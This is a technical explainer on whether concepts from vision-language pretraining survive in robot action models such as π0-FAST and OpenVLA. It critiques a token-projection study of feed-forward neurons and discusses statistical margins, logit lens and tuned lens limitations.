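# Whether semantic concepts from vision-language pre-training survive in robot action models, and how to measure it

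## How a vision-language model becomes a robot action model, and what survival can mean

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text that outputs text, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. The starting network is called the VLA's source VLM, and the extra training is called action fine-tuning.

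The source VLM can name a cup, recognise a stop sign and use the word "slow" correctly in a sentence. After action fine-tuning, the same network outputs movements. The main reason for starting from a VLM was to give the robot those concepts, so it matters whether they survive. Several research groups have tried to measure this and disagree, partly because "survive" can mean different things.

Two source VLMs and the action models built from them recur in this work. PaliGemma is the source of π0 and π0-FAST, and Prismatic is the source of OpenVLA. These models are not new, but *When and What to Prune?* (2026), a study of how to make VLAs more efficient to run, still includes OpenVLA and π0 among its representative models.

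PaliGemma has three parts (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, *PaliGemma*, 2024). An image encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 vectors. A single linear layer converts these to the vector size the language model uses for its tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model, Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, then processes the image and prompt together and writes an answer token by token. PaliGemma's image-and-text training used a billion examples of captioning, reading text in images, answering questions and finding objects. Finding objects requires answers that contain coordinates, so 1,024 vocabulary entries stand for positions in the image instead of words. Prismatic has the same design, but with a larger language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and an image encoder that combines two pretrained networks.

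### Three ways of producing movement

A language model outputs tokens from a vocabulary, but controlling a robot arm requires continuous numbers. An action for a single arm typically consists of seven numbers: three for the hand's displacement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) divides the range of each number in an action into 256 equal bins and assigns a vocabulary entry, called an action token, to each bin. With a flag in front that marks the end of the task, a complete action reads, for instance, "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". One of the two source VLMs already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, so *RT-2* uses those. In the other, it overwrites the 256 least-used entries. *OpenVLA* (2024) also overwrites the least-used entries, because Llama's vocabulary has only 100 free slots. Suppose that nearly all sideways movements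 in the recordings lie between −2 and +2 centimetres. A movement of +1 centimetre then falls into bin 192, and the network has to output the action token for that bin.

Training on these tokens uses the ordinary language-model loss, which for OpenVLA counts the action tokens only:

$$L = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{actions}} \log p(y_t \mid \text{image, instruction, earlier tokens})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token for the movement that the human demonstrator made. The loss falls only when the network gives that token a higher probability. The correct token is never a word, and words affect the loss only because the probabilities over the whole vocabulary add up to one, so training lowers their scores wherever the model should output an action. RT-2 (Brohan et al.) is an exception because it mixed web images and text into the same training, so part of its loss does train the model to predict words.

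Binning works badly when the robot needs many commands a second. At 50 a second, neighbouring commands hardly differ, so a network can reach a low loss by copying the previous token. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) therefore compresses each second of movement before turning it into tokens. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each dimension, which rewrites the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, as JPEG does with images. It then scales and rounds the wave coefficients, so that most become zero. Byte-pair encoding, a method from text processing, gives frequent combinations of coefficients a single token each. This reduces one second of two-armed shirt folding from 700 tokens to 53. The new tokens again overwrite the least-used vocabulary entries, and the VLA that learns to predict them is called π0-FAST. The loss has the same form as with bins, but the tokens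 are harder to interpret. A bin stands for an amount of movement in one dimension at one moment, whereas a FAST token may combine wave components from several dimensions, so it need not correspond to any direction or speed a person could name.

The original π0 has no action tokens in its vocabulary. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attach a separate network of 300 million parameters to PaliGemma. This action expert receives information from the VLM's internal vectors and outputs continuous numbers, 50 future actions at a time. It learns by flow matching. Let $A$ be the demonstrated block of actions, $\varepsilon$ a block of random noise of the same size, and $\tau$ a number between 0 and 1. During training the expert receives the mixture $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$ and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the action:

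$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon)\rVert^2$$

where $o$ stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and $v_\theta$ is the expert's prediction. On the robot, the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each adding one tenth of the predicted direction. If the noise for some joint is 1 and the right value is 3, the right direction is 2, and ten steps of 0.2 arrive at 3. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, $\varepsilon - A$, which does not fit their own stepping rule.) This loss rewards closeness to the demonstrated movement. The vocabulary plays no part in it, so words are not even competitors.

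The choice between tokens and an action expert may affect how closely the robot follows instructions. On DROID, a large and varied collection of robot recordings, Pertsch and colleagues found that π0 with its action expert often ignored the instruction, while π0-FAST followed it more closely. They did not establish why. The expert takes about 100 milliseconds to generate a second of movement, compared with 750 for π0-FAST, which helps explain why both designs are still used. π0's successor, described in *π0.5* (2025), has both FAST tokens and an expert. In that model, information passes from the VLM to the expert but not back, and the expert has no access to the FAST tokens.

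OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, predicts continuous values by regression. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several tokenisers that learn their codes from action data, one of them guided by a frozen vision-language network, so the link between action tokens and meaning can be less arbitrary than in OpenVLA. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) often uses "π0" for a model whose vocabulary contains action tokens, which must be π0-FAST.

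### Where a concept could be inside the network

Gemma and Llama 2 are both transformers, that is, stacks of layers with the same structure. At every token position the network keeps a running vector, and each layer adds its output to it. In the vocabulary of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, this vector is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling,

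$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$. The attention output $a_l$ brings in information from other positions, for example from the part of the image that shows a cup to the word "cup" in the instruction. The feed-forward output $m_l$ depends on the one position alone. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

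The feed-forward layer is itself a sum, as Häon and colleagues write it:

$$m_l = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is that neuron's value vector. The value vectors are part of the weights, so they are the same for every input. The input determines only how much of each one is added to the stream.

At the end, the unembedding matrix $W$ turns the last residual vector $h_L$ into a probability for every vocabulary entry:

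$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_L)$$

$W$ has one row per vocabulary entry. The score of "slow" is the dot product of its row with $h_L$, and the softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, the rows for action tokens are in the same matrix as the rows for words, so researchers can multiply other internal vectors, including value vectors, by $W$ and list the highest-scoring words (token projection). In π0, the path from camera to movement goes through the action expert, not $W$.

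### Why concepts might persist, and why they might not

Researchers hope that a VLM's concepts will carry over to the robot model because robot data is comparatively scarce. The largest collections of robot recordings hold between a hundred thousand and a million examples, according to *OpenVLA*, while VLMs learn from far more images and text. No robot dataset will include every object and phrase that might come up in a household. A model that kept the VLM's concepts would only have to learn how to move.

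RT-2 gave this hope its best early support. With objects, backgrounds and surroundings absent from the robot data, it succeeded about twice as often as the next best systems. Brohan and colleagues also gave it instructions such as "move apple to 3" and "push coke can on top of heart", which used symbols absent from the robot recordings. Across such tests, their best version succeeded more than three times as often as the strongest baseline. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch did very poorly, so the VLM weights did contribute something useful. But Brohan and colleagues also included web data in RT-2's robot training, and when they left it out, the robot generalised less well, which they attributed to forgetting. RT-2 is therefore weaker evidence for the many VLAs trained on robot data alone.

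OpenVLA is one of those, and its results are mixed. Its developers tried several source VLMs and found that the choice mattered most when the robot had to pick the right object out of several. Replacing IDEFICS-1 with LLaVA raised success on five such tasks by 35 percentage points. Differences between source VLMs evidently survive action fine-tuning, though such a gain could come from better image features rather than from semantic concepts. In one set of real-robot tests, OpenVLA beat RT-2-X, a later RT-2 model with 55 billion parameters, in every category except the one that depended on unseen objects, instructions and concepts from the internet. The developers expected this because RT-2-X had more web pretraining and continued to train on web data. RT-2-X is also about eight times as large as OpenVLA, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap in that category is due to forgetting.

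There are good reasons to expect some loss of semantic concepts. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, blame a mismatch between the data of the two stages. The images and text in robot recordings differ from those on the web, and a VLM assigns very low probability to the strings of rarely used tokens that encode actions, so training has to change the network substantially before it outputs them. Developers commonly let all the weights change. If they add a new action module, its random starting weights can produce training updates that damage the VLM. The training is also long. OpenVLA went through its dataset 27 times, while one or two passes are normal for a language model. The plain action loss has no term that protects the VLM, although some developers use training recipes that do protect it.

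It also contains no term that erases concepts, and the formula for the feed-forward layer suggests that some could survive because training barely changes them. Training corrects each value vector in proportion to its neuron's activity. If robot recordings from kitchens never activate a neuron that responds to stop signs, its value vector will hardly change. But the layers before it do change, so a picture of a stop sign may no longer activate the neuron after training, which would leave the concept stored in the weights but never activated.

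### Stored, decodable, used, available

That possibility is one reason to split the word "survive" into four. Take the concept "slow".

The concept "slow" is stored if something specific to it remains in the weights, such as a value vector that gives its highest scores to "slow", "slowly" and "gradual" when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. A researcher can look for such a vector without running the robot, so finding one doesn't show whether the corresponding neuron ever becomes active.

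"Slow" is decodable if one can read it from the model's activations while the model runs. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on these activations, here to tell "move the cup slowly" from "move the cup quickly". Success on this pair would prove little, because the word is in the prompt and almost any network carries some trace of its input. It also wouldn't show that the later layers or the action expert respond to the trace the probe picked up.

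A model uses the concept "slow" if the concept affects the arm's movement. Researchers can test this by intervening, for instance by forcing the "slow" neurons to a high value and measuring the arm's speed. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that their token lists do not prove a causal link between concepts and behaviour, and they then carry out interventions of this kind, called steering. A change in speed shows that the concept can affect movement, but not that it does so when it should. An arm may slow down when an experimenter sets neurons to values they never reach in ordinary operation, and still move at its usual speed when a person says "slowly".

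The concept "slow" is available to a robot if it is enough for the robot to choose the right movement. A robot passes the test if it is told to carry a full cup slowly, with wording and a cup that were not in the robot data, and it does so. It must be able to carry the cup at either speed, because a robot that never learned a slow carry would fail even if it still had the concept. Brohan and colleagues observed that web training taught RT-2 no new motions but let it use the ones it had in new situations. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) deals with this limit on motor skill by keeping the movement fixed and easy, so that success depends on recognising the right target.

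Much of the testing takes place in simulation. LIBERO is a collection of robot arm tasks, grouped into suites that vary the layout, objects, goal or task length. SimplerEnv, or Simpler, simulates real robot set-ups, such as picking and placing with a WidowX arm. Teams often fine-tune a VLA on LIBERO's demonstrations before testing it there. A high score is then evidence of skill at familiar tasks, but it reveals very little about whether the model retains concepts those tasks don't require.

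Showing that a concept survived also requires showing that the source VLM had it. Robot recordings come with instructions that contain nouns, verbs and colours, so a VLA could learn "red" from them rather than inherit it from the VLM. Finding "slow" in π0-FAST is therefore weak evidence of survival without the same measurement on PaliGemma and, ideally, on a network of the same design trained only on robot data.

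## Reading concepts from the feed-forward weights: PaliGemma compared with π0

Häon and colleagues compared PaliGemma with π0, the robot model built from it. They took neurons from the feed-forward layers of both models, turned each neuron's value vector into a list of vocabulary tokens, and looked for a theme in each list. Because the comparison uses only the weights, it can test whether concepts are stored but not whether they affect movement.

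They preferred single neurons to sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of internal features from data. Open robot datasets are small and probably don't cover every concept a VLA might have kept from its VLM, whereas reading the weights requires no data.

### From a value vector to a list of tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) developed the method on two text models in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The method starts from the feed-forward layer's sum of value vectors, $\sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$. In these models, the activity $f_i(x)$ is the dot product of the layer's input with another fixed vector, the neuron's key, passed through a nonlinear function. A neuron therefore becomes active on inputs that resemble its key.

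Let $u_t$ be the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $t$. If one applied that matrix to the residual stream $h$ right after neuron $i$ had made its contribution, the probability of $t$ would be

$$p(t) \;\propto\; \exp(u_t \cdot h)\;\exp\big(f_i(x)\; u_t \cdot w_i\big)$$

The product $u_t \cdot w_i$ is a fixed score that neuron $i$ gives to token $t$, and sorting the vocabulary by this score produces the neuron's list. Suppose that "slow" has a score of 2, "table" has a score of 0, and the neuron's activity is 0.5. The neuron then multiplies the weight of "slow" by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, and leaves "table" alone, so "slow" becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to "table". (In π0-FAST the activity is a product of two terms and can be negative, in which case the neuron pushes its top tokens down.)

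To find out whether such lists mean anything, Geva and colleagues drew ten random value vectors from every layer, 160 from a model trained on Wikipedia and 120 from GPT-2. Graduate students in natural language processing read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and noted any pattern shared by at least four tokens. They labelled each pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For the Wikipedia model, they also had a label for names. One list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi".

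The students matched 37% of the top tokens to some pattern in GPT-2 and 55.1% in the Wikipedia model. When they read lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, they still matched 16% and 22.7%. So people find patterns in noise fairly often, but they rarely find semantic ones. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for real vectors and 4% for random vectors, and in the Wikipedia model the random vectors had none. Häon and colleagues report no random vectors for their own lists, so their count of semantic patterns is more trustworthy than their count of all patterns.

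Two other results from the text models support the method. The combined output of a whole feed-forward layer is much harder to read than single value vectors. Excluding stopwords and punctuation, patterns covered 11.8% of GPT-2's top tokens for whole outputs and 36.7% for single vectors. The lists also predicted what neurons do. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons with words such as "safe" and "thank" on their lists and fixed the neurons' activity at a high value. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting text.

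*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, still includes the projection of value vectors. It mainly cautions that the method assumes internal vectors share a space with the output vocabulary. Robot models pose a further difficulty because they output actions rather than the words that the projection lists.

### Which model "π0" is

The robot model that Häon and colleagues call "π0" in this comparison is π0-FAST. The token lists they print for it contain FAST codes, and the top ten tokens of one neuron in layer 1 are all codes. *openpi*, the code released by π0's developer, Physical Intelligence, includes both π0 and π0-FAST. In a public copy, *tokenizer.py* maps each of π0-FAST's codes to an entry near the end of PaliGemma's vocabulary, just before the last 128 entries. The captions on Häon and colleagues' project page also call the model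 on the physical robot π0-FAST.

This limits the result to a model that learned movement through its vocabulary. Physical Intelligence trained its base models on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and for π0-FAST nearly all of the training targets were action tokens. The exceptions were the text "Action: " before the action tokens, and a vertical bar and an end marker after them. The comparison doesn't show whether the value vectors of the flow-matching π0 changed more or less than those of π0-FAST.

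### What the lists look like

Häon and colleagues drew ten random value vectors from each of the 18 layers, 180 per model, and called a vector meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They then called the pattern non-semantic if a shallow rule about the form of the tokens could explain it, such as the same first three letters, and semantic otherwise. When a list had several patterns, the one with the highest-ranked token decided the label. These are some of their examples, with the lists shortened:

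| Model | Layer | Label | Pattern | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 3 | none | none | strick, campa, laun, increa, accla, reluct |
| PaliGemma | 6 | non-semantic | variable names from program code | EndGlobalSection, SourceChecksum, NSCoder, EditorBrowsable |
| PaliGemma | 6 | semantic | websites that supply images | pixabay, gettyimages, shutterstock, unsplash, uefa |
| PaliGemma | 14 | semantic | mice and keyboards | mouse, keyboard, keys, KEY, Mouse, clavier |
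| π0-FAST | 1 | non-semantic | action tokens | codes 701, 689, 706, 695, 714 |
| π0-FAST | 14 | none | none | maneu, shenan, affor, impra, increa, accla |
| π0-FAST | 15 | semantic | strong | tough, strength, toughness, strongest, strong |
| π0-FAST | 18 | semantic | given names | javier, jorge, alberto, felipe, ricardo |

For their steering experiments, Häon and colleagues also searched π0-FAST for neurons with particular words on their lists. A neuron for "high" has the Chinese character for "high" on its list, along with Turkish "yüksek" and Dutch "hoog". A neuron for "fast" has "quick" and "quicker". These words match "high" and "fast" in meaning but not in spelling, which is good evidence that π0-FAST's weights group some tokens by meaning. Other lists are harder to classify. For example, "low, lower, LOW, lows" fits the rule about the first three letters, so a strict reader might call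 it non-semantic.

A few neurons have both words and action codes on their lists. One list includes "slow" and "slowly" alongside action codes 1403 and 1327. Häon and colleagues don't report what movements these codes stand for. If they stand for small movements, the neuron would be a direct link in the weights between a word and what it means for a robot.

Keyword search proves that semantic neurons exist in π0-FAST, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample. In their random sample, Häon and colleagues found patterns throughout both models, many of them semantic, at similar rates. They concluded that robot training does not destroy the organisation of concepts in the feed-forward layers.

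The scoring rule makes the overall rate of meaningful patterns less informative, because it counts a list of action tokens as a meaningful, non-semantic pattern. If robot training had turned some word neurons into action neurons, the semantic rate would have fallen, but the overall rate could have stayed the same. Action tokens also reveal which model a list came from, so anyone judging the lists would often have known.

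### How much 180 neurons can show

"Similar" needs a margin of error, and the text accompanying the result gives none. Suppose that the true share of semantic neurons is close to one half in both models. For two independent samples of 180, the standard error of the difference between the shares is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.5}{180} + \frac{0.5 \cdot 0.5}{180}} \approx 0.053$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 percentage points. With shares near 30% it would still be more than 9.

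Even if the two samples had exactly the same rate, the real rate could still have fallen from 50% to about 40%. The neuron indices in Häon and colleagues' lists go above 275,000, so a drop of 10 percentage points would affect more than 27,000 neurons. The sample is evidence against a collapse, because 180 neurons would have been enough to detect one if robot training had left only one neuron in ten with a semantic pattern.

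Ten neurons per layer give very little information about any single layer. The margin of error for a difference within one layer is about 44 points, so a heavy loss confined to the last two or three layers could easily go unnoticed.

Halving the margin of error to 5 points would take about 770 vectors per model. Geva and colleagues' annotators averaged 8.5 minutes per vector, so annotating both models would take more than 200 hours.

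A more serious limit is that the two samples probably contain different neurons. Häon and colleagues report selecting ten value vectors at random from each layer of the two models, and don't mention using the same positions in both. None of their examples shows the same neuron before and after robot training. If they drew the samples separately, the chance that the samples share even one neuron is only about one in ten.

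The result therefore describes the rates of semantic neurons, not the individual concepts they encode. PaliGemma's neuron for mice and keyboards might have become a neuron for drawers in π0-FAST without changing the count of semantic neurons. A model could replace a large share of its concepts this way and keep the same rate. Häon and colleagues list as a limitation that a value vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, so this isn't far-fetched.

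Pairing the neurons would be easy because fine-tuning doesn't reorder them. Neuron 5,000 of layer 14 in PaliGemma is still neuron 5,000 of layer 14 in π0-FAST. If 10% of sampled neurons gained or lost a semantic pattern, the margin of error for a paired sample of 180 would be under 5 points instead of 10. One could also measure the overlap between every neuron's old and new top-30 lists without annotators. That would show which lists stayed the same, but a person would still have to judge whether a changed list had also changed its theme.

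### Action tokens in every layer, and the claim about a quarter of the neurons

Häon and colleagues also measured what share of the value vectors' top 100 tokens were action tokens in each layer of OpenVLA and π0-FAST. The share was highest in the last layer and at least a few percent in every other layer. They take this to mean that the models refine their choice of action from the earliest layers on, with no sharp switch from understanding the task to controlling the arm.

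A few percent is more than expected by chance. In PyTorch's documentation for a tokeniser of this kind, 256 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary are action tokens, or 0.8%. If every token were equally likely to appear, a top-100 list in OpenVLA would contain less than one action token on average.

But tokens aren't equally likely to rank among a neuron's top tokens, and the vocabulary entries now used for actions existed before robot training. Geva and colleagues found a small group of value vectors in the upper layers of their text models that promote rare tokens, and OpenVLA's action tokens overwrite the rarest entries in its vocabulary. In PaliGemma, the end of the vocabulary probably also holds the codes for positions in an image. Some neurons may therefore have favoured these entries before they were used for actions. The natural baseline is the same count for the same entries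 in the source VLMs, but Häon and colleagues report the count only for the robot models.

The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that robot training rewired less than 25% of the feed-forward neurons for predicting actions. The only layer-by-layer measurement behind this claim is the share of action tokens in top-100 lists, which cannot be converted into a share of neurons. For example, suppose the lists of 100 neurons contain 20% action tokens overall. Twenty neurons might have lists made up entirely of action tokens while the other eighty have none, or all 100 might have 20 action tokens each, in which case every neuron has acquired a link to actions.

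The count can also miss real changes or include neurons that stayed the same. It would miss a neuron whose list changed from kitchen words to colour words, because neither list contains action tokens. A token's score is $u_t \cdot w_i$, and training can alter the token's row $u_t$ as well as the neuron's value vector $w_i$. If training lengthened the rows for action tokens, those tokens would rise on the lists of neurons whose value vectors already pointed partly in their direction, even if no value vector had changed. The true share of rewired neurons could therefore be below 25% or far above it. Comparing each neuron's value vector in PaliGemma and π0-FAST would measure the change more directly.

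### Further training on DROID

For their third result, Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned further on DROID, the large collection of robot recordings. Both are already robot models, so this comparison cannot show whether PaliGemma lost anything in becoming π0-FAST.

For each token, they counted how many top-100 lists contained it in each of the two models, and compared the counts with a two-proportion z-test. Let $x_1$ be the count before DROID training, $x_2$ the count after, and $n$ the number of lists per model. Then

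$$z = \frac{x_2/n - x_1/n}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\cdot 2/n}}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{x_1+x_2}{2n}$$

The numerator is the change in the token's share of lists. The denominator is the size of change that chance would typically produce if the true share had stayed the same. By convention, a $z$ above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant. When a token appears in only a small fraction of the lists, $\bar p$ is small and the formula reduces to roughly $(x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt{x_1 + x_2}$.

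The tokens with the most extreme values were almost all action tokens. Before DROID training, action tokens were spread fairly evenly across the lists. Afterwards, some became much more common and others rarer, which makes sense for a model that now produces movements for one type of robot.

Words changed much less. Häon and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's instructions and found that most of them appeared more often after the training, 1.2 times as often on average, with an average $z$ of 1.0. A word that went from 55 lists to 66 would have these values. An increase of that size isn't significant for a single word, but chance is unlikely to explain why most of 200 tokens moved in the same direction.

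The contrast between words and action tokens is partly due to the test, because $z$ grows with the number of occurrences. A token that went from 5,500 lists to 6,600 has also become 1.2 times as common, but its $z$ is 10. If action tokens appear on far more lists than any single word does, they will dominate a ranking by $z$ even when words change by the same proportion. The test also assumes two independent samples, but these are the same neurons before and after further training, and the count appears to include all of them. The $z$ values are therefore more useful for ranking changes than for testing significance.

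Häon and colleagues suggest that the instructions used in robot training may help keep words in the value vectors. A better test of whether π0 inherits concepts from PaliGemma would use words that PaliGemma had learned but that never occur in the robot instructions. Häon and colleagues report no separate count for such words.

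## What lists of tokens can and cannot show

Comparing a neuron's token lists in PaliGemma and π0-FAST cannot establish whether a concept survived, because each list is computed only from the neuron's value vector and the unembedding matrix. It leaves out when the neuron is active and what later layers do with its output.

### The list depends on the tokens as well as the neuron

Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional vectors and a neuron with the value vector $w = (1, 0.2)$. The unembedding row of "slow" is $(0.9, 0)$, so "slow" has a score of $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 0.2 = 0.9$. An action token starts with the row $(0.1, 0)$ and a score of 0.1. Robot training then moves this row to $(1.2, 0.5)$, which raises the action token's score to $1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3$, above that of "slow". The neuron has not changed, but anyone comparing its token lists from before and after training would think that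 it had turned from a word neuron into an action neuron.

One can separate the two causes. If $u$ and $w$ are the token's row and the value vector before training, and $u'$ and $w'$ are the same vectors afterwards, then

$$u' \cdot w' - u \cdot w = (u' - u)\cdot w \;+\; u' \cdot (w' - w)$$

The first term (1.2 in the example) is the part due to the token, and the second (0) is the part due to the neuron. For PaliGemma and π0-FAST, the check is to multiply each model's value vectors by both models' matrices. If π0-FAST's value vectors produce PaliGemma's lists when multiplied by PaliGemma's matrix, the neurons have kept their old directions. A simpler precaution is to rank only words, excluding from both models' lists the entries that π0-FAST uses for actions. In the example, "slow" then stays at the top.

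How far the rows move depends partly on whether the model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. Gemma, and therefore PaliGemma, uses one matrix for both, while Llama 2 has a separate matrix for each. In OpenVLA, which is built on Llama 2, action training changes the output row for "slow" only to lower the word's probability. In π0-FAST, which is built on PaliGemma, the same row also represents "slow" whenever the word occurs in an instruction, so training can move it for reasons unrelated to output. Movement in the rows, rather than in the neurons, could therefore also explain the DROID result, in which common instruction words appeared on 1.2 times as many lists after further training.

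Models also rescale each entry of the residual stream by a learned factor just before the final multiplication. Geva and colleagues checked that their findings on text models also held with this step included. Comparing lists from before and after robot training requires the same check, because training can change these factors, and that can change every list at once.

### Weights that barely move keep their lists

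Suppose that training changes a value vector from $w$ to $w + \delta$ and leaves the rows alone. Before training, token $a$ was ahead of token $b$ by a margin $m = (u_a - u_b)\cdot w$. Afterwards the margin is $m + (u_a - u_b)\cdot\delta$. The added term can't be larger in size than $\lVert u_a - u_b\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the order is certain to stay the same if

$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \frac{m}{\lVert u_a - u_b\rVert}$$

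A top-30 list keeps all its members if this holds for every pair of one token on the list and one off it. If the rows also move, their movement uses up some of the same margin.

In the toy model, let "table" have the row $(0.2, 0.6)$, and so a score of 0.32. "Slow" is ahead by 0.58, and the two rows are 0.92 apart. The value vector has a length of 1.02 and can change by up to 0.63 in any direction without putting "table" ahead. That limit assumes the worst case, in which the whole change goes toward closing the gap. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 entries, so a change in a random direction typically moves the margin by only about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or one forty-fifth, as much as a worst-case change of the same size. Training does not change weights at random, but much of the change it makes to a neuron may not affect the margin between "slow" and "table".

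Similar lists are therefore to be expected wherever training changed the weights only a little, and they don't show that anything still activates the neurons. In PaliGemma and π0-FAST, a neuron's activity is

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(v_i \cdot x)$$

where $g_i$ and $v_i$ are two further weight vectors and GELU is a smooth function that is zero at zero. The value vector $w_i$ does not appear in this formula. One could set every $g_i$ in π0-FAST to zero, which would switch off all its feed-forward neurons, and every token list would remain exactly the same.

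Häon and colleagues do not report how far π0-FAST's weights are from PaliGemma's. The two models' similar rates of semantic neurons could mean that the concepts survived heavy retraining, or that the value vectors hardly moved. The distance $\lVert w' - w\rVert / \lVert w\rVert$, where $w$ is a neuron's value vector in PaliGemma and $w'$ is the same neuron's value vector in π0-FAST, is easy to compute for every neuron. A useful comparison would be to add random changes of the same size to PaliGemma's value vectors and count how many token lists stay recognisable. If nearly all do, the fact that lists persist through robot training isn't informative.

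A neuron's activity has to be measured separately from its token list. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, which studies language models that sometimes write, while reasoning, that they are being tested. The researchers ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning. They used token lists only afterwards, to describe some of the neurons. If a neuron was less active in the test sentences, they reversed its value vector before reading its list. They also repeated the procedure at three stages of a model's training and found more neurons whose activity differed in the test sentences after the last stage, when the model mentioned tests more often.

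The robot version would give PaliGemma the same images with instructions containing "slowly" or "quickly", find the neurons whose activity differs between the two, and check whether those neurons still respond differently in π0-FAST.

### What happens between the neuron and the output

A neuron in layer 3 of PaliGemma has fifteen more layers above it. Activating it changes the residual stream, and the later layers respond to that change. The full effect on the score of token $t$ is, again leaving out the rescaling,

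$$\Delta s_t = f_i\, u_t\cdot w_i \;+\; u_t \cdot \sum_{k>l} (\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k)$$

where $\Delta a_k$ and $\Delta m_k$ are the changes that the neuron causes in the attention and feed-forward outputs of each later layer $k$. Token projection computes only the first term. If the second is larger and has the opposite sign, a neuron with "slow" at the top of its list will make "slow" less likely.

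The same problem affects the logit lens, which applies the final multiplication to the whole residual stream at an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_l)$$

The logit lens shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at layer $l$. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for teaching the technique, gives an example of how this can mislead. When a language model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the word "Tower". Copying that internal vector into a sentence about the city of the Colosseum, a method called activation patching, changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The vector did contain information about Paris, but someone who read only the top token would have predicted "France".

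Early layers pose a further difficulty, because they may represent information in a different form from the one the unembedding matrix expects. Think of a map with its axes rotated: the places are all there, but the usual coordinates lead to the wrong ones. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, a text model, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on one example prompt, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The tuned lens introduced there learns a correction for each layer:

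$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

The matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ are trained on ordinary text, with the model frozen, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens produced interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the same prompt, and its predictions were generally closer to those of the final layer. To use the correction for a single neuron, one would rank tokens by $u_t \cdot A_l w_i$ instead of $u_t \cdot w_i$.

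A tuned lens is harder to use on robot models because it learns to predict the model's final output, and π0-FAST outputs action tokens. A lens trained on π0-FAST would learn to turn an internal representation of "slow" into action tokens, and the word might never appear. One could instead train the lens on PaliGemma with text and apply it to both models, but it would be fitted to PaliGemma's representations. If robot training has changed how the early layers represent concepts, the lens could miss concepts that π0-FAST still has. To check for this, one could train a second lens on π0-FAST, again with PaliGemma's text predictions as the target, and see whether the words reappear. There is some risk that a trained lens supplies the association with a word itself rather than finding it in the model, so this second lens would need testing on text it was not trained on.

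Results from one model may not carry over to another either. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested a method that tries to make language models more factual by contrasting the final prediction with the logit lens prediction at an earlier layer. On one measure of truthfulness, it improved the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 from 26% to 32%, but Llama 2 of the same size, the language model inside OpenVLA, stayed at 29%, and several other models gained nothing or got slightly worse. The method assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across the layers, but in the models whose layers they plotted, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers jumped at the same layer. This is a reason to be cautious about Häon and colleagues' claim that VLAs refine their choice of action from the earliest layers on. Action tokens on early lists don't show that the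 model is already choosing an action there.

### Mixed neurons and scattered concepts

Geva and colleagues' annotators found an average of 1.5 patterns per value vector in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2. The count of semantic neurons in PaliGemma and π0-FAST uses only each neuron's pattern with the highest-ranked token, so it would not change if a neuron with patterns for both "slow" and "safe" lost one of them in training.

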